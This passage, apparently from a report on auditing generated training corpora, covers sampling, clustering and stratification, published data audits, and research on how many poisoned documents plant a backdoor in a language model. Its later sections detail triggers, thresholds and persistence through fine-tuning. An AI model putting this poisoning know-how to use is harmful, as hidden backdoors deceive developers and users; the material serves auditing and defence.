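Suppose the developer of a billion-document corpus includes 10 million of the documents ten times each in the training data, and all 250 bad documents are among them. The training data then contains 1.09 billion documents, counting repeats, of which 2,500 are bad. A sample of 10,000 from the list of unique documents still has a 0.25% chance of including a bad one, while a sample of the same size from the full training order has a chance of about 2.3%.

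Sampling from the training order makes sense if the auditor cares about the documents the model trains on most often, but documents that appear only once are slightly less likely to be drawn. Auditors can sample from the training order, the list of unique documents, or both, but they need to state which one their limit applies to. Even if an audit shows that less than 0.03% of unique documents are bad, the rate in the training order could be higher, because a few bad documents may appear there many times.

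### Reading from a few files

Developers store large corpora in many separate files. In cluster sampling, a reviewer might pick 10 of 1,000 files at random, each holding a million documents, and read 1,000 random documents from each. Every document then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being read, the same as if the reviewer had drawn 10,000 documents at random from the whole corpus. But documents in the same file often come from the same source, prompt or machine, so the reviewer may see only ten kinds of document, with a thousand similar examples of each.

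Suppose a fault on one machine has ruined a whole file of a million documents. That is 0.1% of a billion-document corpus, more than three times the limit of 0.03%. A random sample of 10,000 documents from the whole corpus would contain about ten of the ruined ones, and would contain none only once in 22,000 tries. A reviewer who opens ten files would miss the ruined file 99% of the time and report a clean sample.

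If all 250 planted documents are in one file, an audit of ten random files will miss that file 99% of the time, even if it reads every document in the ten, which would take one person about 83 years. Reading the same number of documents drawn at random from the whole corpus would catch at least one planted document 92% of the time. If the audit reads only 1,000 documents from each of the ten files, the two methods are about equally bad, with a 0.22% chance of success for the ten files and 0.25% for a simple random sample of the same size.

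Statisticians measure the cost of clustering with the design effect. *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters* defines it as the variance of an estimate from a cluster sample divided by the variance from a simple random sample of the same size. (The variance measures how much the estimate would change from one sample to another.) When reviewers read the same number of documents from each file, the formula, which Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives for animals in herds, is

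D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ

Here b is the number of documents sampled from each file, and ρ measures how alike documents in the same file are. If they are no more alike than documents from different files, ρ is 0 and D is 1, so no precision is lost. If every file is either entirely good or entirely bad, ρ is 1 and D equals b.

*Mapping the risk of Rift Valley fever in Uganda* shows how much clustering can increase the required sample. The researchers would have needed 385 animals if each one counted as an independent observation. They planned to test 25 per herd and took a ρ of 0.3 from earlier work in Kenya, which gave a design effect of 8.2 and raised the sample to about 3,150.

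Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent draws. With 1,000 documents from each of ten files and a ρ of just 0.01, the design effect is about 11. The 10,000 documents are then equivalent to about 910 independent draws, and the limit rises from 0.03% to roughly 0.33%. If ρ is 1, they are equivalent to only ten draws, one for each file, and a clean sample is consistent with about 26% of the corpus being bad.

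The auditor can't estimate ρ from a clean sample, because it contains no bad documents whose grouping could be measured. The Ugandan researchers could borrow a value from a similar survey, but an auditor usually has no earlier corpus with known faults of the same kind. It is better for reviewers to draw documents individually from the whole list, so that clustering in the corpus does not weaken the limit. Vets sample by herd because travelling to a farm takes time, but a program can easily fetch 10,000 single documents from a thousand files.

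Taking every 100,000th document after a random start may be a reasonable compromise for a generated corpus, depending on the order of the list. Zhang and colleagues found that sampling at fixed intervals was as accurate as random sampling for their websites. But if a program turned each web page into four documents, one per prompt template, and always stored them in the same order, every 100,000th document would come from the same template, because 100,000 is a multiple of four, and the reviewers would never see documents from the other three.

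### Using the generator's records

A developer who generates a corpus can record the prompt template, source page, generator version and time for every document, details that people who collect web pages rarely have. The auditor can use these records to divide the corpus into groups, or strata, and sample each one. Stevenson notes that this gives more precise estimates when items differ less within groups than between them. Faults that come from a particular prompt fit this pattern because they are concentrated in the documents generated from it.

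Take a corpus of a billion documents from 10,000 prompt templates, with 100,000 documents from each. If one template is wholly faulty, a sample with one random document per template is certain to include a faulty document. A simple random sample of 10,000 includes one only 63% of the time, because by chance it contains no documents at all from about 3,700 of the templates. The advantage shrinks when only some of the template's documents are bad:

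| Bad documents from the one faulty template | Chance of catching one, one document per template | Chance of catching one, simple random sample |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (all) | 100% | 63% |
| 50,000 | 50% | 39% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 250 | 0.25% | 0.25% |

Sampling by template requires no extra reading, and the ordinary limit on the whole corpus still holds. When every template produced the same number of documents, a sample with one document from each is never more likely to be clean than a simple random sample of the same size. Sampling by template is therefore worth doing whenever the records exist, even though it hardly helps to find 250 planted documents.

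If the templates differ in size, drawing one document from each no longer gives every document an equal chance of selection. A document from a template with 1,000 outputs would be a thousand times as likely to reach a reviewer as one from a template with a million. The auditor can correct for this by weighting each find in proportion to the size of its template, or avoid it by taking more documents from the larger templates. FinePhrase has only four templates, and a simple random sample of 10,000 documents would contain about 2,500 from each anyway, so the auditor would do better to group its documents by source website or by the machine that produced them.

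Records are less useful against an attacker who can falsify them, for example by labeling planted documents as the output of an ordinary template. But software can compare the records with every document in the corpus, which requires no sampling. Minder and colleagues report that their generator processed 51,399,997 documents and that 51,384,207 of the stored reflections contain text. The difference of 15,790 matches the roughly 15,800 empty entries they attribute to errors in parsing the generator's output. With counts this exact, 250 extra documents would be noticeable. If an attacker replaced 250 documents instead, the totals would still agree, and only hashes made when the generator wrote the documents could reveal the change.

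### One corpus or everything a generator writes

A random sample from a finished corpus gives an upper bound on the share of bad documents in that corpus, wherever they came from. Developers may also want to know how often the generator makes mistakes, so that they can use it again without repeating the audit. A clean sample can support a conclusion about that rate too, but only if the generator's settings stay fixed.

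The upper limits on the corpus's error rate and the generator's error rate differ even when reviewers read every document. If they correctly find no bad documents among all one billion, the corpus's error rate is zero. By the rule of three, the generator's error rate could still be as high as three in a billion, because the next billion documents would be new draws from the same process.

The settings include more than the prompt. While preparing their generator, Minder and colleagues tried to save memory by storing some intermediate results in a less precise number format. This corrupted the outputs, so they went back to the more precise format and froze the configuration before the main run. Even if the model and prompt were identical, a clean sample from one configuration would not have shown that the other's outputs were clean.

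A developer who changes a setting halfway through can still use a random sample of the finished corpus to put an upper limit on its share of bad documents. Only the documents generated after the change count toward a claim about the generator as it now runs. If these are half of a sample of 10,000, the upper limit for that claim is 3/5,000, or 0.06%.

Minder and colleagues annotated 10 million documents in a pilot run, then ran the generator from scratch on the full set. If both runs used the same settings and the same kind of source documents, a clean sample from the pilot would be good evidence about the generator's mistakes in the full run. It would not be evidence about files that somebody secretly added to the corpus afterwards.

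The source documents are the hardest setting to hold fixed. A generator that rewrites encyclopaedia articles well may do much worse with medical forums, so its error rate applies only to the mixture of sources on which it was measured. If an attacker has altered the generator to produce bad output only when a source page contains a certain phrase, the error rate could be zero on one set of web pages and much higher on another.

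## What published sample audits have found

Two teams that published human audits of generated training data in 2026 read 150 and 100 documents, and each found faults in more than a tenth of its sample. When faults are that common, a small sample is enough to measure their rate and sometimes to identify their cause. Audits of web data have used samples thousands of times larger and could estimate the rates of much rarer things, but software did most of the searching and people looked at little or none of the sample.

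### Common faults in small generated sets

In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models for programming contests on about 200,000 generated tasks. Each task came with a solution and a set of tests, each pairing an input with the output a correct program should print. There was no answer key, so they ran several model-written programs on each input and took the most common output as correct. The program that did best on these tests became the task's solution.

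The researchers then checked 150 randomly chosen tasks by hand. Fifteen were not well defined, 19 had a wrong solution, and 19 had wrong test outputs. Nineteen out of 150 is 12.7%, but with a sample this small, the true rate of each error could be from about 8% to 19%, or 16,000 to 38,000 tasks in the whole set.

Some tasks asked for a function with a given name and inputs but did not say what the program should read or print. Their tests had an empty expected output, which a program can match by printing nothing. This flaw explained 94% of the wrong test outputs, or about 18 of the 19 tasks if the figure counts tasks. Software can easily recognise an empty output, so Wu and colleagues added a filter that rejected this pattern before they assembled the final corpus.

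A sample of 25 tasks would include at least one example of a fault that affects 12% of tasks about 96% of the time. But it would contain only about three examples, and the researchers might not have realised that one cause explained nearly everything. They also tested their voting method on 500 real contest problems with known answers, and it chose the wrong output for about 5% of tests. That experiment could not measure how often their generator wrote tasks with nothing to print.

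If the filter removes only those 18 tasks, one of the remaining 132 still has wrong outputs, which gives an upper limit of 4.7/132, or 3.6%. This is a little optimistic because the researchers designed the filter after seeing these tasks, and a fresh sample would be a fairer test. The 94% refers only to test outputs, so many of the wrong solutions may have stayed in the corpus.

A sample of 150 is much smaller than the 10,000 documents of the earlier examples, but reading it all would take about 145 hours, not much less than reading 10,000 documents from FinePhrase. The average task and solution come to about 18,400 tokens, mostly the model's reasoning, and would take nearly an hour to read in full.

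In *Agent-R²*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited a set of about 4,000 tasks for training agents, which are models that work in several steps with tools such as web search. Each task combined real files from the web with generated instructions and generated marking criteria. Software had already discarded about 6,000 of 10,000 candidates, and a strong model had attempted the rest.

Reviewers who inspected 100 of the surviving tasks judged 15 impossible to complete from the instructions and files. In 14, the question only partly matched the work it was based on, for example by asking for descriptive figures where the original called for a simulation. Five had files that didn't belong together, including one that mixed specifications for graphics chips with data on Bitcoin-mining machines. The marking criteria were much better. Tasks have about 15 criteria each on average, and the reviewers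 found only two wrong ones, both caused by calculation errors.

Pan and colleagues do not say whether they drew the 100 tasks at random. If they did, between 9% and 23% of the whole set is probably impossible to complete, with a best estimate of about 600 tasks. If they picked the tasks some other way, the figures describe little beyond those 100. The data was useful either way, since training on it raised a small model's score on GDPval, a test of professional work, from 32.4% to 51.0%.

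Reviewers' comments can also show that an apparent fault is harmless. For *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), native speakers read 317 random claims from a generated test set in four languages. They rated about 90% of the English, Chinese and Spanish claims good, but only 66% of the Hindi ones. According to their comments, 13% of the Hindi claims had only a minor problem with the phrase "among OECD countries", which the researchers later decided was acceptable. Without the comments, the generator would have looked considerably worse at Hindi than it was. (There were only 49 Hindi claims, so even a perfect result would have left an upper limit of about 6%.)

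### Average scores and larger generated corpora

Some developers ask reviewers for a score instead of a yes or no. *HumanLLM* (2026) describes a training set that a model distilled from people's own writing. Graduate students rated 120 examples from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that the example was plausible and the model had made nothing up. Two students rated each example, and the average score was 4.65.

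An average rating of 4.65 is hard to convert into a share of bad documents. It could mean that 35% of the ratings were 4 and the rest were 5, so the set has many small blemishes. It could also mean that nearly 9% of the ratings were 1, the worst possible, and the rest were 5, which would be a serious problem. Publishing the number of ratings at each level would show which is true.

Comparable figures from human readers are hard to find for generated corpora of hundreds of billions of tokens. Developers often describe using another model to check the text. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a corpus of questions and answers that a model wrote about web documents. A second model checked 8,000 random documents and gave a point for each question and answer that the source text fully supported. The average score was over 95%. The developers also did what they call a manual qualitative check.

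*It's All Training* reports a classifier's ratings of the educational value of 100 English documents from the SYNTH corpus. SYNTH averaged 2.23 on a scale from 0 to 5, and the next best corpus, a filtered collection of web text, averaged 1.72. The 95% intervals don't overlap, so 100 documents per corpus were enough to rank the two. A sample that size would be of little use for finding rare problems, because a problem that appears in none of the 100 documents could still affect up to about 3% of the corpus.

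*BhashaKritika* (2025), which describes a generated corpus in Indian languages, made more use of human annotators. Under its guidelines, they score sample outputs for qualities such as grammar and faithfulness to the prompt. The purpose was to compare generators, a sensible step before paying for a large run. However, ratings of trial outputs don't establish an upper limit on the share of bad documents in the finished corpus.

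None of these scores comes from people counting bad documents in a random sample of the finished corpus. Most developers could do such a count, since the 190 hours needed to read 10,000 FinePhrase documents is small compared with the work of building the corpus.

### Estimating rare images in a web dataset

CommonPool is a public dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web. It is a successor to LAION-5B, which its makers withdrew in 2023 after a researcher matched some of its images to known child abuse material. To find out how much personal information CommonPool contains, Hong, Hutson and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1% of it, or 12.8 million items, in April 2025 (*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, 2025).

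To find résumés among the 12.8 million images without checking each one by hand, the researchers used software to read any text in the images and searched it for words such as "resume" and "curriculum vitae". The search returned 3,770 results, of which 3,634 had images they could download. People then reviewed these by hand and kept 805 that were legible and not obviously fake. Finally, the researchers looked for each person online and confirmed 168 matches, accepting a match only if a public profile or news article shared the name and at least three other details with the résumé.

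Because the sample was one item in a thousand, the 168 confirmed résumés suggest about 168,000 in the whole dataset. The researchers gave a 95% interval of 136,000 to 200,000 and reported the lower end as their headline figure. Even that figure is cautious, because the search missed résumés that lacked its keywords and many real people have no public profile. The 805 résumés that looked real would scale to about 805,000.

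Without human checks, Hong and colleagues would have scaled up the keyword matches and estimated about 3.6 million résumés, over four times the estimate based on matches that looked real to a person. Other software in the audit also produced false matches, flagging random strings of digits as identity or account numbers.

The audit of faces used a smaller sample, 100,000 random images. CommonPool's download program blurs faces that a detection algorithm has marked. To see what the algorithm had missed, the researchers ran a second detector, made by Amazon, on the sample. It found a face in 1,445 images where the first algorithm had found none. People checked these detections and found that 854 were human faces, 357 were drawings, and 234 were not faces.

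That is 0.85% of the sample, which extrapolates to about 109 million images in CommonPool, with an interval of 100 to 119 million. Most of the faces were very small, so the images may not identify many people. But the figure excludes faces that both detectors missed, and images in which the first algorithm detected one face and missed another.

The precision of these estimates depends mostly on how many examples the researchers found. If an audit finds k examples of something rare, the 95% margin of error is roughly 2/√k of the estimate. This is about 15% for 168 résumés and about 7% for 854 faces. Hong and colleagues' intervals are somewhat wider because they allowed for making several estimates at once. A 20% margin requires about 100 examples. Confirmed résumés make up one item in 76,000, so finding 100 requires a sample of about 7.6 million items. A person reading 10,000 random items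 would have a 12% chance of seeing even one.

The researchers also found credit cards with their security codes, passports and children's birth certificates. They point out that the presence of such material can matter legally, however small its share of the data.

The audit sampled from CommonPool, which is a table of links, and 21.4% of the sampled links no longer worked. The audit therefore describes what somebody would have downloaded in April 2025. A 2023 download used to train a model would contain images that the auditors could not see.

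### Repeating an audit across corpora

Researchers have been auditing web text for years. One example is *Quality at a Glance* by Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2022), an audit of multilingual datasets from the web. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, place it among studies that describe corpora through broad properties such as language, source and document quality. They wanted to find the particular phrases that spam leaves behind. (This is a different Zhang from the one who compared samples of websites.)

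A program builds a vocabulary from a small part of a corpus by repeatedly joining characters that often occur together, so that common phrases become single tokens. Software looks up each token on the web, and a language model sorts it into one of six categories: normal, adult, gambling, gaming, video and anomalous. No human reads the sample. The researchers consider only tokens with at least three Chinese characters, and count every category except "normal" as pollution.

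They applied this to 11 open corpora. In the Chinese part of OSCAR, 83% of these longer tokens were polluted, mostly with adult content. In mC4, another multilingual corpus, 25% were polluted, mostly with gambling content. Five of the more carefully filtered corpora were below 1%. They also examined the raw Chinese text in Common Crawl, the archive behind many of these corpora, once a year from 2021 to 2026. Pollution rose from 35% to 80% over that period, despite a sharp fall in 2024.

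These are percentages of longer tokens, and the percentage of bad documents could be very different. Spam repeats the same phrases many times, and repetition is what turns a phrase into a single token, so the method probably gives spam extra weight. The video category also includes ordinary phrases such as "watch online".

The differences among the cleanest corpora are doubtful too. The model misclassified 2.7% of tokens when the researchers tested it, so its mistakes alone could account for much of the 0.5% pollution in the cleanest corpus, though not for the 83% in OSCAR.

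For ten of the corpora, Zhang and colleagues used samples of between 0.19% and about 2%. To save time, they took each sample from the beginning of the corpus rather than at random. In a test on Common Crawl, this was 22 times faster and gave almost the same results. This result is reassuring for common phrases in a corpus with no particular order, but the rule of three still applies only to random draws.

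If the 0.19% sample had been a random draw of documents, and careful readers had found nothing bad in it, they could have put an upper limit of about 1,600 on the number of bad documents in the entire corpus. The actual method can't support such a limit, because a phrase has to occur many times in the sample before it becomes a token. A few hundred planted documents would therefore not show up in the results.

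The method is better suited to measuring whether cleaning works. ChineseWebText, one of the 11 corpora, has a full version and a more strictly filtered one. Pollution was 2.35% in the full version and 0.50% in the filtered one, and gambling phrases fell from 0.22% to 0.02%.

### How much a clean result would have excluded

All of these audits found bad documents. The figures below show, by the rule of three, what finding none would have meant. They assume random draws and reviewers who recognise every bad document. The last column also assumes that someone planted 250 documents in the corpus.

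| Audit | Sample | Corpus | Limit on the share | Limit on the count | Chance of including any of the 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 100 | 4,000 | 3% | 120 | 99.8% |
| Wu and colleagues | 150 | 200,000 | 2% | 4,000 | 17% |
| Hong and colleagues, faces | 100,000 | 12.8 billion | 0.003% | 384,000 | 0.2% |
| Hong and colleagues, résumés | 12.8 million | 12.8 billion | 0.00002% | 3,000 | 22% |

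The smallest sample has the best chance of including a planted document, because its corpus is so small that 250 planted documents would make up over 6% of it. The largest sample has only a 22% chance of including one, and the chance of finding it would be lower still, because people looked only at images that the software had flagged. A search for the word "resume" doesn't flag a planted image of something else.

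The small audits were worth the effort for ordinary quality control. A developer can read 150 documents, trace the most common fault to its cause, fix it, and draw another 150 to check the fix. The next fault will usually be rarer and take more reading to find. Ten examples of a fault are often enough to recognise a pattern. To find that many, reviewers need to read about 80 documents if the fault affects 12% of them, 1,000 if it affects 1%, and 100,000 if it affects one in 10,000. For faults that rare, it makes sense to have software search for candidates first, as Hong and colleagues did.

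## How many bad documents it takes to change a model

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that planting 250 documents in the training data created a working backdoor in models of every size tested. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as smaller ones, but the extra text gave no protection. In a large corpus, limiting the share of bad documents is therefore little help against this kind of harm. Such a limit is much more useful against harms that grow with the share, such as a general decline in prediction quality.

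### 250 documents at every size tested

The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They used about 20 tokens of text per weight, the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended in 2022 for training the best model with a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. This gave eight combinations of model and corpus, and the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions. They trained each combination three times with each number of poisoned documents, which produced 72 models.

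The backdoor was meant to make a poisoned model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers gave each model 300 test passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of its continuations. Perplexity measures how hard text is to predict. At a perplexity of 50, guessing the next token is about as hard as guessing a fair draw from 50 possibilities. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

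The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% of the corpus for the largest. Yet the backdoor appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents at every model size, with the closest agreement in the runs that used 500 poisoned documents. If the attack's success had depended on the poisoned share of the corpus, it should have become much weaker as the models grew.

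The threshold count for a behaviour is the smallest number of bad documents that produces it in an experiment. Here it is 250, but the researchers tested no numbers between 100 and 250, so 150 might have been enough.

The billion-document corpus of the earlier examples is only slightly outside the range tested in the experiment. At FinePhrase's average length, it would hold 360 billion tokens, about 40% more than the largest corpus tested. However, the poisoned documents were nearly five times as long as the average FinePhrase document, and 250 shorter ones might do less. The largest real corpora are much further outside that range. The biggest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on 58 times as many tokens as the experiment's 13-billion-weight model, and the biggest Trinity model has about 30 times as many weights.

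### Separating the count from the share

Souly and colleagues checked their result with a different behaviour, a trigger that makes the model switch from English to German. This is a more demanding test than gibberish because the model must keep writing coherent text. To save computing, they used Pythia, a family of models released with copies from many stages of training. They took a 6.9-billion-weight model from halfway through pretraining and continued training it with poisoned examples mixed in.

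The share of poisoned examples ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but models that had trained on the same number of poisoned examples switched language about equally often. The researchers also took copies of the model from about a quarter of the way, halfway and almost all the way through pretraining, and poisoned each at the same learning rate, which controls how far each training step shifts the weights. All three needed about the same number of poisoned examples to learn the backdoor. In a separate check, a poisoned model scored almost the same as the original on eight standard ability tests, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor.

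Fine-tuning showed the same pattern over a wider range of dataset sizes. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. They varied the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the attack's success depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. In similar experiments on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the model switch to German more than 80% of the time. This was true in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, so the same number worked even when its share of the data was 100 times smaller.

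To measure how much the size of the dataset still mattered, they searched for a formula that fitted the results. For Llama, with n examples in total and b of them poisoned, they obtained

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b)

As b grows, 0.86^b approaches zero, so n matters less and the success rate levels off at 86%. The formula gives an 80% success rate at about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000, so a hundred times as much data raises the requirement by only three or four examples. The researchers caution that other formulas would also fit their data, so this one is unreliable for datasets far larger than those they tested. For Pythia, the best formula did not include dataset size.

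The learning rate had a bigger effect than the clean data did. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1,000 examples, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. The threshold therefore depends on the training method as well as the behaviour, and an auditor who uses the figure of 250 assumes that the developer trains in a broadly similar way.

### Why extra clean text protects so little

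The main experiment increased model size and corpus size together, which makes its result harder to interpret. Larger models learn from fewer examples, so their greater ability to learn might roughly cancel the effect of diluting the poison with more clean text. Souly and colleagues mention this possibility.

Some of their other results suggest that dilution is weak even without a larger model to offset it. The threshold hardly changed between runs that trained models of the same size on half and double the usual amount of text, a fourfold difference. It also hardly changed in the fine-tuning runs, where the amount of data varied a hundredfold.

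A plausible reason is that clean documents do not contain the trigger. Ordinary text about cooking or contract law has no examples of the trigger followed by normal writing, so nothing in it directly counters the backdoor. Training on clean text still changes the weights and may weaken the backdoor as a side effect, but more slowly than training on such examples would.

Souly and colleagues also suspect that the number of training steps matters. In each step, the training software processes a batch of examples and adjusts the model's weights once. When the researchers packed many poisoned examples into the same batch, models needed more of them to learn the behaviour. They hypothesise that this is because each batch allows only one adjustment. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through a large corpus, almost every one falls in a different batch.

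Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, mathematically analyse a single artificial neuron that sorts inputs into two classes. They calculate how strong a trigger must be when a fraction π of one class is poisoned. The required strength is proportional to π^(−1/2) if the neuron can only weigh the features it started with, and to π^(−1/4) if it can learn a new feature from the data. When the poisoned share falls a hundredfold, the attacker needs a trigger ten times as strong in the first case but only about three times as strong in the second.

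This could help explain why attacks on large models need so few bad documents, since such models do learn new features, but it does not explain why the number stays constant. Even in the easier case, the attacker has to strengthen the trigger as the share of bad documents falls, whereas Souly and colleagues kept theirs the same. The analysis also covers only a single neuron, which is far simpler than a language model.

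### Higher and lower thresholds

Models that match images with captions showed a sign of the same pattern four years earlier. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) planted 300 examples in datasets of between 50,000 and 3 million, and the backdoor worked about equally well in all of them. With 75 examples, it worked in datasets of up to about a million but was weaker at two and three million. A fixed number of bad examples can therefore become less effective as the dataset grows if that number is close to the minimum needed. The smallest number that worked for Souly and colleagues was 250, so 250 might also fail in a corpus many times larger than theirs, where 500 or 1,000 would still work.

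The 2021 models also went through their training data 30 times, so they processed each planted example 30 times. When a developer repeats data, as some developers of generated corpora do, a count of distinct documents understates the model's exposure to bad documents.

Carlini and Terzis also tried a narrower attack, which changed how a model classified one particular image. Three planted examples among 3 million succeeded 40% of the time. An attacker who wants only one wrong answer, rather than a rule that applies to any input, seems to need very few documents.

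Other behaviours need far more than 250 bad documents. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across 161 fine-tuning runs on generated conversations, whether a behaviour took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. No behaviour took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data.

Complicated triggers require even more bad documents. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) describes fine-tuning experiments in which the trigger was a set of up to ten strings that all had to be present. With nine strings, some runs failed to learn the rule from 10,000 examples, and with ten, most failed. Souly and colleagues had left open whether more complex behaviours require more bad documents, and these results suggest that they can.

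An auditor therefore has no single number to guard against. For a simple backdoor in a pretraining corpus, 250 documents is a reasonable planning assumption, because an attack of that size has been shown to work. Other kinds of harm may take fewer documents, and some behaviours that an attacker might want would take more.

### Whether the behaviour survives later training

Most developers fine-tune a model after pretraining, so a backdoor matters to users only if it survives that training. Souly and colleagues measured their main backdoor at the end of pretraining and did not put those models through realistic later training. Their smaller experiments suggest that backdoors fade. When they trained Pythia on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the German backdoor slowly weakened. They could not explain why the speed depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. When they fine-tuned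 Llama on all the poisoned examples first and then on 100,000 clean ones, the backdoor almost completely disappeared.

The researchers also imitated safety training by fine-tuning models to answer German questions in English, with German standing in for harmful output. A hundred such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 cut it nearly to zero in Pythia. This test favoured the developer, because the examples trained directly against the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't choose examples so well.

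*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result for preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. Poisoning 2% of the fine-tuning data created a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time, but clean preference training afterwards deactivated it.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* tests whether poisoned data can shift a model's opinions without a trigger. The researchers planted passages that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often a model preferred that company in questions it had not trained on. They kept the poisoned share of tokens fixed as models and corpora grew, then fine-tuned every model on clean conversations. The table gives the change in this preference rate, in percentage points, compared with a clean model of the same size.

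| Weights | Change at 0.001% poison, before fine-tuning | Change at 0.1% poison, before fine-tuning | Change at 0.1% poison, after fine-tuning | Fraction retained at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

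Fine-tuning removed most of the planted preference, and it removed more from larger models. At the higher rate, the two largest models retained less than 15% of the effect, compared with 40% for the smallest. At the lower rates, the largest model retained about a fifth.

In the 0.001% column, poisoned tokens make up the same share of every corpus, but the largest corpus holds 20 times as many of them as the smallest, and the effect is nearly four times as large. This is consistent with the number of poisoned tokens mattering, not only their share. It isn't conclusive, because larger models may learn more from the same material.

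Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, obtained the opposite result on persistence. They poisoned 0.1% of a corpus of 100 billion tokens, pretrained models with up to 4 billion weights, and then put them through a full sequence of clean fine-tuning, preference training and practice on tasks with checkable answers. The planted behaviour survived, and it was stronger in larger models. With one kind of trigger, it appeared on 13% of test prompts in the smallest model, 52% in the middle one and 93% in the largest. With another kind, it appeared on only about 10% in the largest. (The researchers counted a prompt if any of 32 attempts produced the behaviour, so the rates for a single attempt are lower.)

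These results may be compatible. Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations gives a model plenty of practice at answering questions, which may overwrite a planted opinion. It may not affect a behaviour that depends on a trigger, because the trigger doesn't occur in the clean data. This is a guess, and it doesn't account for the backdoor that clean preference training deactivated. The experiments also differ in the amount of poison and the measure of success.

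The amount of poison made a large difference in Hu and colleagues' experiments. Their 0.1% corresponds to about 500,000 documents. In a run with the weaker trigger, 500,000 documents produced the behaviour on 20% of prompts after all the later training, while 2,500 produced it on 1.4%. The exact numbers mean little, because they trained only one model at each of the lower amounts and an intermediate amount gave a rate below 1.4%. Even so, 1.4% was clearly above the zero they measured without the trigger.

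This makes 250 a cautious figure for an auditor. A backdoor may need many more documents to work reliably in a released model than to work at the end of pretraining, but nobody has shown that it does. Developers who train on a corpus like SYNTH, with no separate fine-tuning, also skip the stage that might weaken a backdoor.

### Harms that follow the share

A corpus can also make a model worse in general, without any trigger. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether part of the data was corrupted, and compared their perplexity on clean text. They found that the relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law in the poisoned share ε:

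Δ ≈ C × ε^a

The constant C sets the size of the harm, and the exponent a sets how quickly it grows with the share of bad documents. Halving the share halves the harm if a is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if a is 2. Halder and colleagues prove that a should generally be 2 if the quantity minimised in training varies smoothly with the share and the clean model is at a well-defined optimum. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training length. They argue that real training does not meet the conditions of the proof because it stops before the model has learned everything in the data.

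What matters for an audit is that the formula contains the share and not the count. During training, the software minimises an average over the whole corpus:

average loss = (1 − ε) × loss on clean text + ε × loss on corrupted text

Loss measures how poor the model's predictions are. Doubling both the clean and the corrupted text leaves the average loss over the training text unchanged. Adding only clean text lowers ε, the corrupted fraction, and so reduces the corrupted text's influence. This is because clean and corrupted documents here affect the same predictions, whereas clean documents don't train the model's response to a rare trigger.

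A clean sample of 10,000 limits ε to 0.03%. If, for illustration, C is 1, perplexity would rise by at most 0.03% when a is 1 and by far less when a is 2, but it could rise by as much as 1.7% when a is 0.5. To turn a limit on ε into a limit on lost quality, an auditor would have to measure C and a for the model in question. Halder and colleagues did not measure backdoors. They used larger poisoned shares than backdoor studies do, and they warn that their law may not hold for very small shares.

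*Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) similarly adds data quality to the formula developers often use to predict a model's loss from its number of weights and training tokens. A billion good tokens may be worth much more than a billion noisy ones. Data quality in this sense is a property of the whole corpus, so a random sample is well suited to estimating it.

Some faults don't noticeably lower quality. For faults as mild as SmolLM2's bad arithmetic, a developer could tolerate a share far above 0.03%.

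Whether a model learns particular facts can also depend on their share of the training data. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) describes models trained on a mix of made-up biographies and web text. Below a certain frequency, a model learned almost nothing from the biographies, even when it had enough capacity to memorise all of them. The paper's explanation is that a model with limited capacity reduces its average loss most by using that capacity on common material, so it doesn't learn facts that are too rare in the mixture. The required frequency falls with model size, following a power law.

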